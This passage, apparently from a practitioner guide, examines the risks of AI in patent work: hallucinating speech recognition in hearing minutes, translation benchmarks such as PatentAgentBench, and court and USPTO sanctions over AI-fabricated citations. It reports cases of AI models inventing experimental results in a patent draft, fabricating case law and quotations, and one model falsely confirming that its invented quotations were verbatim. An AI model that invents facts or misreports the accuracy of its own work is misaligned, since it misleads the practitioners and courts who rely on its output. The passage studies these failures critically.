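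Requests to correct minutes don't always get an answer. In T 805/08, according to the EPO's published text, an opposition division never reacted to the parties' requests. A refusal can also affect later proceedings. Just Patent Law's *R 0009/21* (2022) reports that after a board refused to correct its minutes in R 9/21, the EPO's highest board said it had to rely on them "as they stand".

So the objection seems right, although the harm is probably rare. The EPO could easily address it by keeping each recording until the time for an appeal has passed and letting the division replay disputed passages. It already keeps recordings of witness evidence until the proceedings end, according to its guidelines, and it doesn't give the parties copies of those either. Keeping recordings longer might encourage more disputes about minutes, but a quick replay would settle many of them.

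Under a partial exception in the data protection statement, the EPO retains all data it holds when someone appeals. A party that appealed as soon as the chair announced the decision might therefore stop the deletion, though it still couldn't listen to the recording.

No board of appeal appears to have ruled on AI-assisted minutes yet, but appeals often take years, so the lack of rulings is weak evidence about how often the minutes are wrong. To guard against errors, a party can bring a colleague to take notes by hand, ask the chair to repeat every withdrawal, and read the minutes on the day they arrive.

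### How often speech recognition goes wrong

The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words people actually said. In a day's hearing, which might run to 40,000 words, transcribing "not" as "now" once would raise the rate by 0.0025 percentage points. A transcript can therefore have an excellent score and still misstate a party's request.

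Speech recognition can add words that nobody said. In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or false authority. They were more common for speakers who paused longer, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts. In a 2025 experiment cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

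Newer speech recognisers still invent text when no one is speaking. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three recent recognisers wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own model. Another fix, *Calm-Whisper* (2025), cut such invented text by more than 80%. *Calm-Whisper* also argues that reviewers can recognise most invented text that occurs within real speech.

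The best evidence on real speech, *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), is less reassuring. It tested seven speech recognisers on company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. The researchers selected clips on which the recognisers disagreed, and annotators checked the transcripts of 3,611 of them against the audio. Depending on the recogniser, 21% to 44% of the transcripts contained invented text. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers deliberately chose difficult clips.

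Most of the invented phrases were very short. On average, ten phrases accounted for 55% of each recogniser's inventions, and the most common included "okay", "thank you" and "yes". A stray "yes" hardly matters on an earnings call, but after the chair's question "Do you withdraw the main request?", the transcript would show a withdrawal. Invented phrases also appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost perfect. Automatic detection worked badly. GPT-4o mini, an older language model, missed more than a third of the affected clips even with the correct transcript for comparison, and most of its alarms were false.

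Sound quality greatly affects how much text speech models invent. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports consistently low rates of invented text for two models on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings, but rates of up to 20% on noisier phone calls. The rate for a hearing with good headsets should be closer to the rate for the Parliament recordings.

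Many people at EPO hearings argue in a foreign language. Speech recognisers that make very few errors on native English don't reliably do as well on accented speech, according to *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), which recorded 57 speakers to test this for one neglected accent. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compared successive generations of recognisers and found that gaps between standard and minority varieties of English persisted. *Beyond WER* (2026) points out that few studies of accented speech count errors on names and technical terms separately.

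Results for technical terms vary widely. In *Agentic-GER* (2026), two recognisers had error rates of 13% and 15% on English terms, and 11% and 35% on Chinese ones. A language model that used the context of the whole recording reduced the 35% to 22%. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives much better results from an internal test, in which the developer's own recogniser got between 94.9% and 99.5% of specialist terms right across 15 industries. But *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which also scores terms separately, concludes that current systems remain weak on them.

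In the minutes, errors in short, common words are probably more dangerous than errors in technical terms. The division has the patent in front of it and will notice if "mesa-etched" is transcribed as "message-etched", but the patent doesn't help anyone tell whether a practitioner said "not" or "now".

### Inventor interviews

When a practitioner records a conversation with an inventor, technical terms and numbers matter more, because no written text exists yet. If the software mistranscribes a number the Osaka engineer gives, the mistake may go straight into the first application. The recording is not part of that application, so the company can't base a later correction on it and would have to pass the *Oda* test.

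An invented phrase could also become a feature that the engineer never thought of. The practitioner can prevent most of these errors by keeping the recording until filing (which raises questions of secrecy) and checking every number and new term in the draft with the engineer, but the parties to an EPO hearing can't do the equivalent.

### Scanned pages and converted files

Comparing the extracted text with the scanned image catches errors such as a lost decimal point or a "10³" that has turned into "103", but the image itself can be wrong. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox machines changed digits while scanning. To save space, they stored one picture of a character and reused it for others that looked similar. On one building plan, three rooms of different sizes were all labelled 14.13 square metres. The digits were sharp, so only someone with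 the paper original could see the mistake.

Word-processor files carry a similar risk, because the patent office's software may display them differently from the applicant's. The errors usually affect equations, subscripts and special characters. In the old Symbol font, for instance, µ is stored as an "m" and only displayed as µ. If a conversion drops the font, "5 µm" becomes "5 mm".

Since January 2024, the US patent office has charged extra for most new applications not filed in DOCX, Microsoft Word's format. Practitioners objected that they would bear the risk of conversion errors, and in 2023 the office indefinitely extended an option to file a PDF of the same text as a backup. PCT applicants can submit the original file with the converted one and use the original to correct conversion errors. Either precaution takes a few minutes on the filing date.

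## PatentAgentBench and other tests of current models

Researchers published several tests of AI on patent texts in the autumn of 2026. Most rely on the usual scores for machine translation, which share a weakness with word error rate. Word error rate counts every word equally, so it barely changes when "not" becomes "now".

### What a BLEU score counts

BLEU, the best-known score, compares a machine translation with a reference, meaning an existing translation that counts as correct. It measures what share of the machine's single words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words:

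BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. B, which penalises short translations, is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if not, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the translation. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. A simpler version, BLEU-1, uses only p₁ and B.

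Suppose the reference for part of the bottle claim is "wherein the filter contains no silver and has pores no wider than 5 micrometres". Two translations of the same passage would score as follows:

| Translation | BLEU | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "wherein the filter contains silver and has pores no wider than 5 micrometres" | 79 | 93 |
| "wherein the filter contains no silver and its pores are at most 5 micrometres wide" | 45 | 67 |

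The first translation covers the opposite products, yet it scores much higher than the second, which is correct but worded differently from the reference. BLEU-1 also ignores word order, so "the second valve opens before the first valve" scores 100 against the reference "the first valve opens before the second valve".

BLEU can still reveal gross failures and, on a large enough test, show that one system is generally better than another, but it can't show whether a particular claim is translated correctly.

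### PatentAgentBench

*PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) tests models on 510 tasks from eight kinds of patent work. Four are searches, such as those for prior art or for patents that a new product might infringe. The others are matching the features of a claim to evidence, drafting an application, replying to an office action (an examiner's written objections), and translating between Chinese and English. Thirty-one professionals, including five senior examiners and fifteen senior patent agents, helped select and check the material.

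Hu and colleagues tested seven models in four agent frameworks (Codex, Claude Code, Hermes and OpenClaw). An agent framework is software that gives a model its task, lets it call tools and collects the result. Claude Opus 5 didn't work with their Codex set-up, which left 27 combinations. The best, Opus 5 with Hermes, averaged 38.4 out of 100 over the eight kinds of work.

The table gives each model's lowest and highest result across the frameworks, for the three kinds of work that produce patent text.

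| Model | Translation score | Drafts that passed | Office-action replies that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.5–69.1 | 53.3–76.7% | 0–22.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0–70.3 | 53.3–66.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 68.9–70.2 | 25.0–63.3% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.7–71.3 | 41.7–65.0% | 0–2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.3–70.7 | 25.0–35.0% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0–67.9 | 5.0–28.3% | 0–5.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.7–71.5 | 1.7–66.7% | 0% |

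### Why the translation scores are so close

It would be a mistake to conclude from the second column that all seven models translate patents about equally well. The score is an average of 881 items in each direction:

- 421 items of ordinary text, which get a word-overlap score. Into English this is BLEU-1, and into Chinese a similar measure called ROUGE-1. Both are averaged with METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and related word forms.
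- 24 whole documents, which get a BLEU score.
- 205 checks that the expected technical terms appear.
- 124 checks that they appear often enough.
- 107 checks of special characters, titles and standard patent phrases.

Competent translations of the same passage share most of their words with the reference and differ in the rest, often only in style. So every competent model gets roughly the same partial credit, and a better translation may not score higher. GPT-5.6-Sol had the best single results for drafting and for replies, yet it came second to last in translation in all four frameworks. Its wording may just differ more from the reference. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with older models. Those that reason before they answer got lower BLEU scores in law, medicine and computing, partly because they chose valid terms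 that weren't in the reference.

The average can also hide a severe failure. Opus 5 scored 66.3 on whole documents from English into Chinese with Hermes, but 9.1 with OpenClaw. Such a low score suggests that much of the text was missing or badly wrong, though Hu and colleagues don't explain it. Whole documents make up only 24 of the 881 items, and English to Chinese is only one of two directions, so this drop took less than 0.8 points off the final score. Higher scores elsewhere offset more than half of that loss, and the final score fell only from 70.3 to 70.0. The framework also counted all of these translations as completed.

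The term checks look more relevant to patents, but they accept only the listed expression, so their low pass rates can't be read as error rates. A check built from IBSA's US patent, for example, would accept "half-liquid" and reject "semi-liquid". In translations into English, the expected terms appeared in 53% to 60% of the items, and 44% to 53% passed the consistency check. Into Chinese, the figures were 62% to 69% and 65% to 80%.

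The consistency check counts all the expected terms in the translation together and passes it if the total is at least as high as in the source. A translation that consistently uses a correct but unexpected word therefore fails. One that uses one expected term too rarely can still pass if it uses another too often. Practitioners can't tell from these figures how often a current model mistranslates a claim or switches terms partway through.

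### Drafts and office-action replies

Drafting and replying have no single right answer, so Hu and colleagues had a newer language model, GPT 6 Sol, mark the results against criteria that experts had reviewed. A document needs 80 out of 100 points to pass. GPT-5.6-Sol with Codex did best, passing 46 of the 60 drafting tasks.

A pass doesn't rule out a critical error. Each draft is graded on about 16 criteria, so if they all had the same weight, failing one completely would lower the score by only about six points. Some of the failures Hu and colleagues describe would be expensive. One invention was a vehicle that confirms the selected driving direction with a slight jolt, and the inventor's disclosure mentioned lights or sounds as optional extras. MiniMax-M3 with Hermes made one of these extras a requirement of claim 1, so a competitor's vehicle that used only the jolt would not infringe.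 Opus 5 with OpenClaw made the same kind of mistake with an optional resin treatment for a battery tray.

MiniMax-M3 with Codex also invented an experiment. The disclosure described a way to recycle semiconductor wafers and contained no measurements, but the draft reported cuts spaced 900 and 500 micrometres apart and stated that the wafer had not broken.

Average quality is also misleading here. GLM-5.3 with OpenClaw had the fourth-highest average for drafts, 83.6, but finished only one of 60 drafts.

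Replies to office actions went much worse. Of the 27 combinations, 21 produced no passing replies. GPT-5.6-Sol with Hermes passed 9 of 40, which is the 22.5% in the table. Its replies looked finished and got full marks for covering every objection, but they scored 47.5 out of 100 for understanding the case and 18.8 for accurate facts and citations. In one European case, Qwen3.8-Max's reply discussed the wrong compounds and documents and didn't answer the examiner's objection.

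These numbers probably understate what the models can do for a practitioner who prepares the material. The results depend heavily on the software framework that runs the model: none of GPT-5.6-Sol's replies passed with Codex, but nine passed with Hermes. In one run, the framework had already extracted the text of a scanned Chinese office action, but GLM-5.3 asked for images of some unclear passages. Its connection couldn't accept images, and it delivered nothing. That failure matters to anyone who wants to automate the job, but it is little evidence of how well the model argues.

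The marking also calls for caution, because OpenAI makes both the judge and GPT-5.6-Sol, and language models tend to favour text from their own family. GPT-5.6-Sol did best in the two kinds of work that the judge marked and poorly in translation, which was scored by a formula. Bias in the judge could explain this pattern, but so could skill at drafting. Hu and colleagues do not report comparing the judge's marks with those of human experts.

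### The company behind the test, and newer models

All nine authors work for PatSnap, which sells patent search and translation software. The company has a commercial interest in low scores for general-purpose tools, although the test doesn't include PatSnap's own translator, so the results don't show that PatSnap's translator does better.

The company's interest is more visible in a related test, the *Patent Translation Bench* (2026), whose page ends by inviting readers to try PatSnap's own translator. The test scores translations in almost the same way as PatentAgentBench. It grades a score of 80 or more as "ready for professional patent use" and one from 65 to 80 as "suitable as a translation aid". All 27 combinations in PatentAgentBench would get the second grade. The test counts an omission only when a translation is less than half as long as the reference, so a model could drop "attached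 to the lid" from the bottle claim, or a third of the description, without being marked down for an omission.

The tested models are no longer the newest. As of December 2026, Anthropic offers Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google, which had no model in the test, offers Gemini 4. The newer models may well draft and argue better. Their translation scores would probably rise very little, because a better translation doesn't necessarily share more words with the reference translation.

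### PatTransBench: a loss in one direction

Su and Cheng collected 12,000 pairs of patent passages for PatTransBench, each with one passage in Chinese and the other in English, Japanese or Korean. They used the pairs to test PatMT2-7B, a small patent translation model, and three compressed versions of it. Compression stores a model's internal numbers less precisely, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster.

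One compressed version, called fp8, lost 4.4 BLEU points from Japanese into Chinese, falling from 48.4 to 44.0. It lost at most 0.3 points in each of the other five directions. The average loss across all six directions was 0.9 points, which a buyer could easily dismiss. A much more heavily compressed version lost nothing from Japanese into Chinese, so the degree of compression doesn't predict the damage. The fp8 version also handled at least 25% more short requests per second than the more compressed version, which gives a translation service a good reason to choose it.

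The effect of the 4.4-point loss on a Japanese applicant is unclear because Su and Cheng did no human evaluation. The loss could reflect harmless rewording or missing negations. They also kept only passages that embedding models, which score similarity of meaning, rated as close matches. This filter removes bad references but may also remove difficult passages.

The broken outputs that passed an automatic check would be obvious to anyone who opened the file. The Tamil one repeated the word for "moreover" 1,949 times. Compression changed which languages failed, and one compressed version fixed Tamil, Mongolian and Uyghur but broke Gujarati. Few applicants need a patent in any of these languages. The risk is in systems that pass files on without anyone opening them, especially if the provider has replaced a tested model with a compressed one.

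### Foreign claims as an answer key

The linked Japanese and US claims of Le and colleagues suggest that granted claims are a bad source of reference translations, even though patents describe the same invention in many languages. The number of claims differed in 78.3% of the pairs in their sample, and in 90.0% of the pairs that matched an application with a granted patent.

If the US examiner makes the applicant add a feature and the Japanese examiner does not, the US reference contains words that a faithful translation of the Japanese claim lacks, so the translation loses points.

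Claims can differ even before an examiner objects. In the fuel-cell example, the first claim of the published Japanese application required an airtight joint around the edges, while the first claim of the US application required that the cells lie in a common plane, so a correct translation of either claim could not match the other.

Le and colleagues know this, and they present their data as a test of drafting for another country rather than of translation. Their results show why it would be a poor translation test. Google Translate had the lowest BLEU score in three of the four main tasks, and a Qwen model that they had trained on 100,000 of the linked examples had the highest scores. The Qwen model scored 33.7, against 21.7 for Google Translate, on the task of turning Japanese applications into granted US claims. It had learned to merge and narrow claims the way applicants do under pressure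 from examiners, but those changes would be critical errors in a filed translation. The model's input also contained only the claims, so it could not check whether the description supported a feature it added.

The translation an applicant files for the national phase of a PCT application is a better reference, because it is supposed to reproduce the original exactly. But people make mistakes too, as "half-liquid" shows. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), two professional evaluators compared five English versions of Japanese texts from 33 companies and ranked the official human translation last, mostly for its style. Those texts weren't patents, and style matters less than accuracy in a patent claim. Still, a model can evidently lose points for differing from a reference that is worse than its own output.

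### TermJudge: judging terms in context

Technical terms remain hard for current systems. According to WMT (2026), an annual translation competition, machine translation of general text is nearly as good as human work for major languages, but texts full of terminology are "still far from saturation".

*TermJudge* is designed to score terms without treating every unexpected word as a mistake. It takes the expected translation of a term from a glossary or, if the glossary has none, uses the system's most frequent translation of that term in the document. Where the translation departs from this, a language model first checks whether the word is wrong. If it isn't, the model checks whether the context justifies the change.

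On 50 biomedical documents, this method agreed with human rankings of the translations more closely than ten other scores did. It was much less reliable on individual words. In ten geoscience articles, TermJudge accepted as correct 398 of the 1,019 errors that human annotators had marked. It flagged four of the 101 cases in which the only fault was inconsistency.

TermJudge also accepts some variation that would be dangerous in a patent, such as changing a term to avoid repetition. That is good style in a research article, but in a claim it invites the presumption that hurt IBSA. A version for patents would have to treat every change of term in the claims as suspect, even if both words are correct.

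The same experiments offer some evidence on glossaries. When the prompt included the preferred translations, the share of wrong terms in conference talks fell from 18.6% to 9.3%, but the models became slightly more likely to use one word for two different source terms. In a patent, a claim might distinguish a filter from a strainer and require one of them to be attached to a lid. If the translation calls both "filter", the reader can't tell which one the requirement applies to.

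### Human graders on patent claims

The most direct evidence about patent claims comes from a 2025 competition in translating them from Japanese into English. *Ehime-U System with Judge and Refinement, Specialized Prompting, and Few-shot* (Edamatsu, Goto and Ninomiya, 2025) describes an entry in which GPT-5 translated the claims, graded its own translations, and revised them based on the faults it found. Human evaluators marked the errors in the translations of 28 claims before and after the revision.

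| | First translation | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors | 18 | 42 |
| Major omissions (included above) | 8 | 24 |
| Minor errors | 119 | 150 |
| Invented content, major or minor (included above) | 10 | 39 |
| Average human score | 86.1 | 81.6 |
| Language model's score, on all 70 claims | 91 | 92 |

The revision improved the punctuation and made the claims sound more like American ones, but it also dropped and added content. The language model rated the result slightly better, while the human evaluators rated it clearly worse. For a practitioner, this is more worrying than the results in the first column, because asking the model to check its own work is an obvious precaution. The section on certified translations covers better precautions.

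GPT-5 is several generations old, 28 claims is a small sample, and the prompt's demand for US claim style may have encouraged the rewriting. Newer models may follow such instructions with less damage. A "major" error is also not quite the same as a critical one. Many of the mistranslations were a wrong "a" or "the", which would be trivial in most texts but can leave it unclear whether a claim requires one lid or two.

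*Findings of the First Patent Claims Translation Task at WAT2025* (Nakazawa, Tsunakawa and colleagues, 2025) reports errors specific to patent translation, but also "serious issues" in the human annotation. The competition's organisers, who wrote the paper, include a Japanese patent attorney. If trained evaluators struggle to mark patent claims reliably, a language model's marks deserve even less trust until someone has compared them with a careful legal reading.

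### Small error rates in long documents

Even a reliable error rate can mislead, because a patent application is long and a single error may be enough. Suppose an application uses technical terms 300 times, and a model gets each use right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

At 99.99% accuracy per use, the chance of a faulty document is about 3%. Both models would show as 100% in a table rounded to whole percentages, but the weaker one produces a faulty document about nine times as often. An applicant who uses the weaker model for ten languages has a 95% chance of at least one error.

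A model that misunderstands a term will often get it wrong every time, so real errors aren't independent. Suppose the 300 uses consist of 30 terms used ten times each, and the model gets each term either always right or always wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance of a faulty document falls to 3%, but a faulty document contains at least ten errors. Consistent errors are harder to notice, and a court may take them as a sign that the applicant intended the wording.

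These figures overstate the risk of critical terminology errors, because not every wrong term changes what a claim covers. But they leave out errors in numbers, negations and references between claims.

The tests are also far too small to distinguish 99.9% accuracy from 99.99%. PatentAgentBench has 205 term-accuracy items in each direction. A model that passed all 205 in one direction could still plausibly have an error rate of 1.5%, and at that rate a document with 300 term uses would almost certainly contain an error. To be reasonably confident of 99.99% accuracy, researchers would need about 30,000 term uses without a mistake, and someone who reads both languages would have to check them all.

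## Patent-office guidance and the Lexos sanctions

No test can show that a particular machine-written document is correct, so patent offices put the risk on whoever files it. In guidance that took effect on 11 April, the USPTO (2024) explained how its existing rules apply to documents written with the help of AI, without adding new ones. Practitioners may use AI to draft claims, descriptions and replies to examiners. The guidance lacks the force of law, but the rules it explains are binding.

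### Candour

Everyone substantively involved in a US application, including the inventors and the practitioner, owes the office a duty of candour and good faith, which they can't transfer to a computer system. They must disclose whatever they know to be material to patentability and promptly correct an earlier statement once they discover that it was wrong. The office once suspended a practitioner for four years because he learned of inaccuracies in a declaration he had filed and didn't correct the record.

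For machine translation, this matters most after someone notices an error. Suppose the bottle company's practitioner gives the examiner a machine translation of a Korean document, and the software has dropped the sentence about the filter. That is an innocent mistake, but if the practitioner discovers the omission before grant, failing to disclose it is a breach.

A chat with a language model can also turn up an old catalogue that the examiner hasn't seen. Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, explains that such a chat can trigger the duty to disclose because of the information in it, not because AI was involved. The practitioner therefore has to disclose the catalogue, but normally not the chat.

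Sending the examiner everything a model finds isn't a safe alternative. Whoever signs a list of prior art certifies that they have reviewed each document on it, and padding the list with irrelevant documents can break the rules. AI searches produce irrelevant documents. In a USPTO pilot, the office's software sends applicants up to ten documents, and one attorney reported that seven "missed the mark by miles", according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026).

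### Signature and reasonable inquiry

A person must sign nearly every paper filed with the USPTO and must enter the signature personally. Software may not insert it, even on the practitioner's instructions, and an AI system can't have an account for filing documents. The USPTO enforced the same signature rule against people before it issued the guidance. Its *Final Order* imposed sanctions in a patent application because someone else had entered the practitioner's signature.

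The signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The USPTO says that "simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry". The signer has to read the paper, look up the citations, and confirm that the factual claims have support and that the legal arguments are tenable. If the signer doesn't, the office can strike the paper, refer the practitioner for discipline or end the proceedings.

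The notice also tells practitioners to check AI drafts of the description and drawings before the first filing, since a later correction may be new matter. It gives particular attention to examples of experiments. An applicant may describe an experiment that nobody has done, but readers must be able to tell, so the text should use the present or future tense. The wafer-cutting results that MiniMax-M3 made up in PatentAgentBench would not meet this requirement. An applicant who drafts the foreign first filing with AI should check it just as carefully, because correcting a technical error in the later US application can mean losing the priority date.

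The notice doesn't mention translation, which leaves open what counts as a reasonable inquiry when an application has been translated. A US practitioner who knows no Japanese can check whether the translation makes sense and fits the drawings, but can't notice a missing paragraph. If relying on the software isn't a reasonable inquiry, somebody who reads both languages presumably has to compare the texts. The practitioner may be able to rely on a competent Japanese firm for that, but this reliance would be hard to call reasonable if the practitioner never asked whether anyone at the firm had made the comparison.

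### When to disclose the use of AI

Applicants have no general duty to tell the USPTO that they used AI, but they must disclose it if the office specifically asks or if the use is material to patentability. Using machine translation isn't material in itself, so an applicant can file a machine-translated text without mentioning the software, although a translation error may well be material.

The Copyright Society criticises the guidance as vague about when applicants must disclose AI use. The guidance's main example of material use was software that had contributed more to the invention than the named inventor. That example relied on inventorship guidance from February 2024, which the office withdrew in November 2025, so the criticism is now stronger. The new inventorship guidance treats AI as a tool, comparable to laboratory equipment, and examiners no longer question inventorship unless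 the application names an AI system as an inventor. IPWatchdog notes that the new guidance binds examiners but not courts.

### Whether the guidance still applies

The USPTO issued the April 2024 guidance in response to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The guidance stayed in place because its force comes from the patent office's own regulations. In April 2026, the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* still listed it as current and listed only the old inventorship guidance as archived. There is no sign the office has withdrawn it since, so practitioners should treat it as in force in December 2026, apart from the passages on inventorship.

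The most useful additions are disciplinary orders. In March 2025 the office reprimanded a lawyer whose trademark brief had cited several non-existent cases. According to the USPTO's *In the Matter of Anthony Matos*, the lawyer had taken the cases from blog posts and articles without reading them. Matos denied using AI to draft the brief, and the office didn't have to settle that point, because failing to read the cases broke the rules either way. It nevertheless ordered two hours of training on generative AI. (Matos had won the trademark case, on an argument about a contract.)

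### Europe and other countries

The European Patent Office's 2026 Guidelines now have a section on AI in their General Part, section 5. It makes the parties responsible for complying with the European Patent Convention whether or not they used AI. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, reports that the new edition adds a paragraph on how AI can support the EPO's own work and a link to the office's AI policy, which describes the EPO as "AI-friendly". (The Guidelines also deal with the AI-assisted minutes.)

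The European text is much shorter than the American one, partly because European law, unlike American law, imposes no general duty to volunteer prior art. The European text doesn't explain how a party should check a machine-written paper.

Elsewhere, the relevant rules are mostly general ones about honesty and skill. The table gives examples from statutes and official regulations. A careless practitioner's legal position is very different in Australia than in Korea.

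| Country | Rule that could apply to false machine-written text | Is carelessness enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Patent attorneys must act fairly and in good faith and know the law and practice; obtaining a patent by fraud is a crime | Not for the crime; possibly for professional discipline |
| China | Applications must reflect genuine inventive work; a 2023 regulation counts content that a computer mainly generated at random as an "abnormal" application | Apparently yes, for randomly generated content |
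| Korea | Obtaining a patent by false or otherwise improper acts is a crime | No |
| United Kingdom | If a patent is only partly valid, a court awarding damages considers whether the owner framed the text in good faith and "with reasonable skill and knowledge" | Yes, it can reduce the damages |
| Canada | Applicants must answer examiners in good faith; a wilfully misleading addition or omission in the patent text makes the patent void | Not for the rule on misleading text |
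| Australia | A court can revoke a patent that the owner obtained by fraud, false suggestion or misrepresentation | Yes, if the false statement contributed to the grant |

Canada's Trademarks Opposition Board also dealt with a suspected AI citation in 2024. It disregarded the cited case, which didn't exist, and said that relying on a false citation is a serious matter, whether accidental or deliberate.

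### Lexos v. Overstock

The fullest judicial account of who is responsible for unchecked AI text in a patent dispute comes from Lexos Media's lawsuit against the online retailer Overstock. Lexos owned three patents on changing the image of a website visitor's cursor. The parties had agreed that "cursor image" meant a movable image whose position the user can control "and that indicates where user input can be received", but Lexos's technical expert left out the second half of the definition. In June 2025 Overstock asked the federal court in Kansas to exclude his testimony, and argued that Lexos couldn't prove infringement without it.

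Lexos filed its two opposing briefs on 7 July. Judge Robinson's order of 2 February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), goes through eleven defects in the brief about the expert. Some of them also appeared in the other brief. They included:

- *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, a case that doesn't exist. The case number belonged to a social security appeal that Robinson herself had handled.
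- Invented quotations from real decisions. Two of these explained that "comprising" allows extra parts, which is correct, so they would have looked familiar to any patent lawyer.
- A discussion of claim wording in *Cordis v. Medtronic* that the patents in that case don't appear to contain.
- *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, which Lexos cited for the view that an expert's wrong claim interpretation needn't lead to exclusion. In the real decision, the appeals court upheld the exclusion of expert evidence for exactly that reason.

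Sandeep Seth, who wrote most of the text, had used ChatGPT to find case law. In one prompt, he told it to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's motion, "with caselaw support". The model supplied cases that fitted the conclusion he had already given it.

Overstock's lawyers looked up the citations and attached a table of the false ones to their reply. Eight days later, Lexos asked for permission to file a corrected brief. Robinson learned of the problem only when she took up that request months later. In December 2025 she let Lexos delete the bad citations but not replace them, which left only three of the case citations in the brief. She also ordered all five lawyers who had signed the brief to explain themselves.

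| Lawyer | Role | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Seth | Outside co-counsel; used ChatGPT and checked nothing | $5,000; removal from the case; must report himself to state disciplinary authorities and file a checking procedure |
| Joe | Lead lawyer and head of his firm; read neither brief | $3,000; must file a checking procedure for the firm |
| Kula | Senior lawyer at Joe's firm; read neither brief | $3,000 |
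| Cooper | Local lawyer in Kansas; read both briefs but looked up no citations | $1,000 |
| Doell | Junior lawyer at Joe's firm; drafted other passages and made small edits | Public admonishment only, which the other four also received |

The fines came to $12,000.

### Why the other lawyers had to pay

None of the other four lawyers knew that Seth had used ChatGPT, and he asked Judge Robinson to sanction only him. Robinson refused because, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The test is what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so good faith isn't a defence, and a signer can't delegate the duty to a colleague.

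Joe and Kula pointed out that their firm banned AI. Robinson was unimpressed, because the firm hadn't explained how it enforced the ban, which in any case didn't apply to an outside lawyer like Seth. Joe and Kula could also have easily avoided responsibility for briefs they hadn't read by not signing them.

Cooper had read the briefs and found nothing suspicious. But out-of-state lawyers can file in that court only through a local lawyer, whose signature gives the papers credibility. Cooper had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier brief, so he could have checked these briefs too. He got the smallest fine because he accepted that checking was his job and described what his firm had changed.

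Robinson excused Doell because his seniors had told him to make minor edits and not to review the argument of a lawyer with thirty years' experience. The decision seems fair, though it does not fit easily with a duty that nobody can delegate.

Seth had been looking after his dying mother and aunt. Robinson was sympathetic, but said he could have asked for more time or for help from his co-counsel. Seth promised never again to use AI to find case law, which she considered inadequate. The promise didn't address either of his mistakes, which were using a tool he didn't understand and not checking the results.

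Other judges may be more lenient with local lawyers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a November 2026 ruling in Delaware that found three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

Overstock won the lawsuit in March 2026 because Lexos's theory of infringement didn't fit the court's interpretation of the claims, according to Law360's *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.Com, Inc*.

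### A second AI as the checker

Unlike Seth, who never checked his citations, Brian Mitchell, a patent attorney in San Francisco, tried to check his with AI. Mitchell represented the firearms accessories maker Magpul in a lawsuit over two patents on ammunition magazines, and had to file a chart of proposed meanings for ten claim terms. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that the chart cited the patents' descriptions 22 times and their prosecution history 26 times, and that only two of these 48 citations were real.

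He had uploaded the documents and asked the model for supporting passages. When he asked it to confirm that the quotations were verbatim, it did. He then gave the results to a different AI, which missed the errors and, as he told the judge, "compounded the problem". He described both tools as top of the line.

The USPTO publicly reprimanded Mitchell in an order dated 27 July 2026. Nikolaidis (2026), in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites*, stresses that the invented citations were to the patent's own record, not to case law. According to IP Update's *Hallucinated help*, Mitchell had never appeared before the USPTO, and the misconduct took place in court. The office's rules still applied to him because he was a registered patent attorney.

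This case resembles patent prosecution more than *Lexos* does, because replies to examiners are full of references to the application and its history. Searching the uploaded documents for each quotation would have exposed the errors in perhaps an hour, without any AI.

### The lesson for prosecution

The USPTO modelled its certification rule on Rule 11, so Robinson's reasoning applies almost directly. Japanese firms commonly draft replies for US practitioners to sign. If the Japanese firm drafted the reply with a language model, the US practitioner is roughly in Cooper's position, or in Joe's if they don't read it. A policy against AI at the US firm would help the practitioner no more than such a policy helped Joe.

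But errors in prosecution are less likely to be caught. Overstock had money at stake and lawyers who looked up every case. An examiner has limited time and no client to protect, and competitors usually take no part until after the patent is granted. A false statement may therefore go unnoticed until the owner sues someone, perhaps ten years later.

### Why a false statement stays in the file

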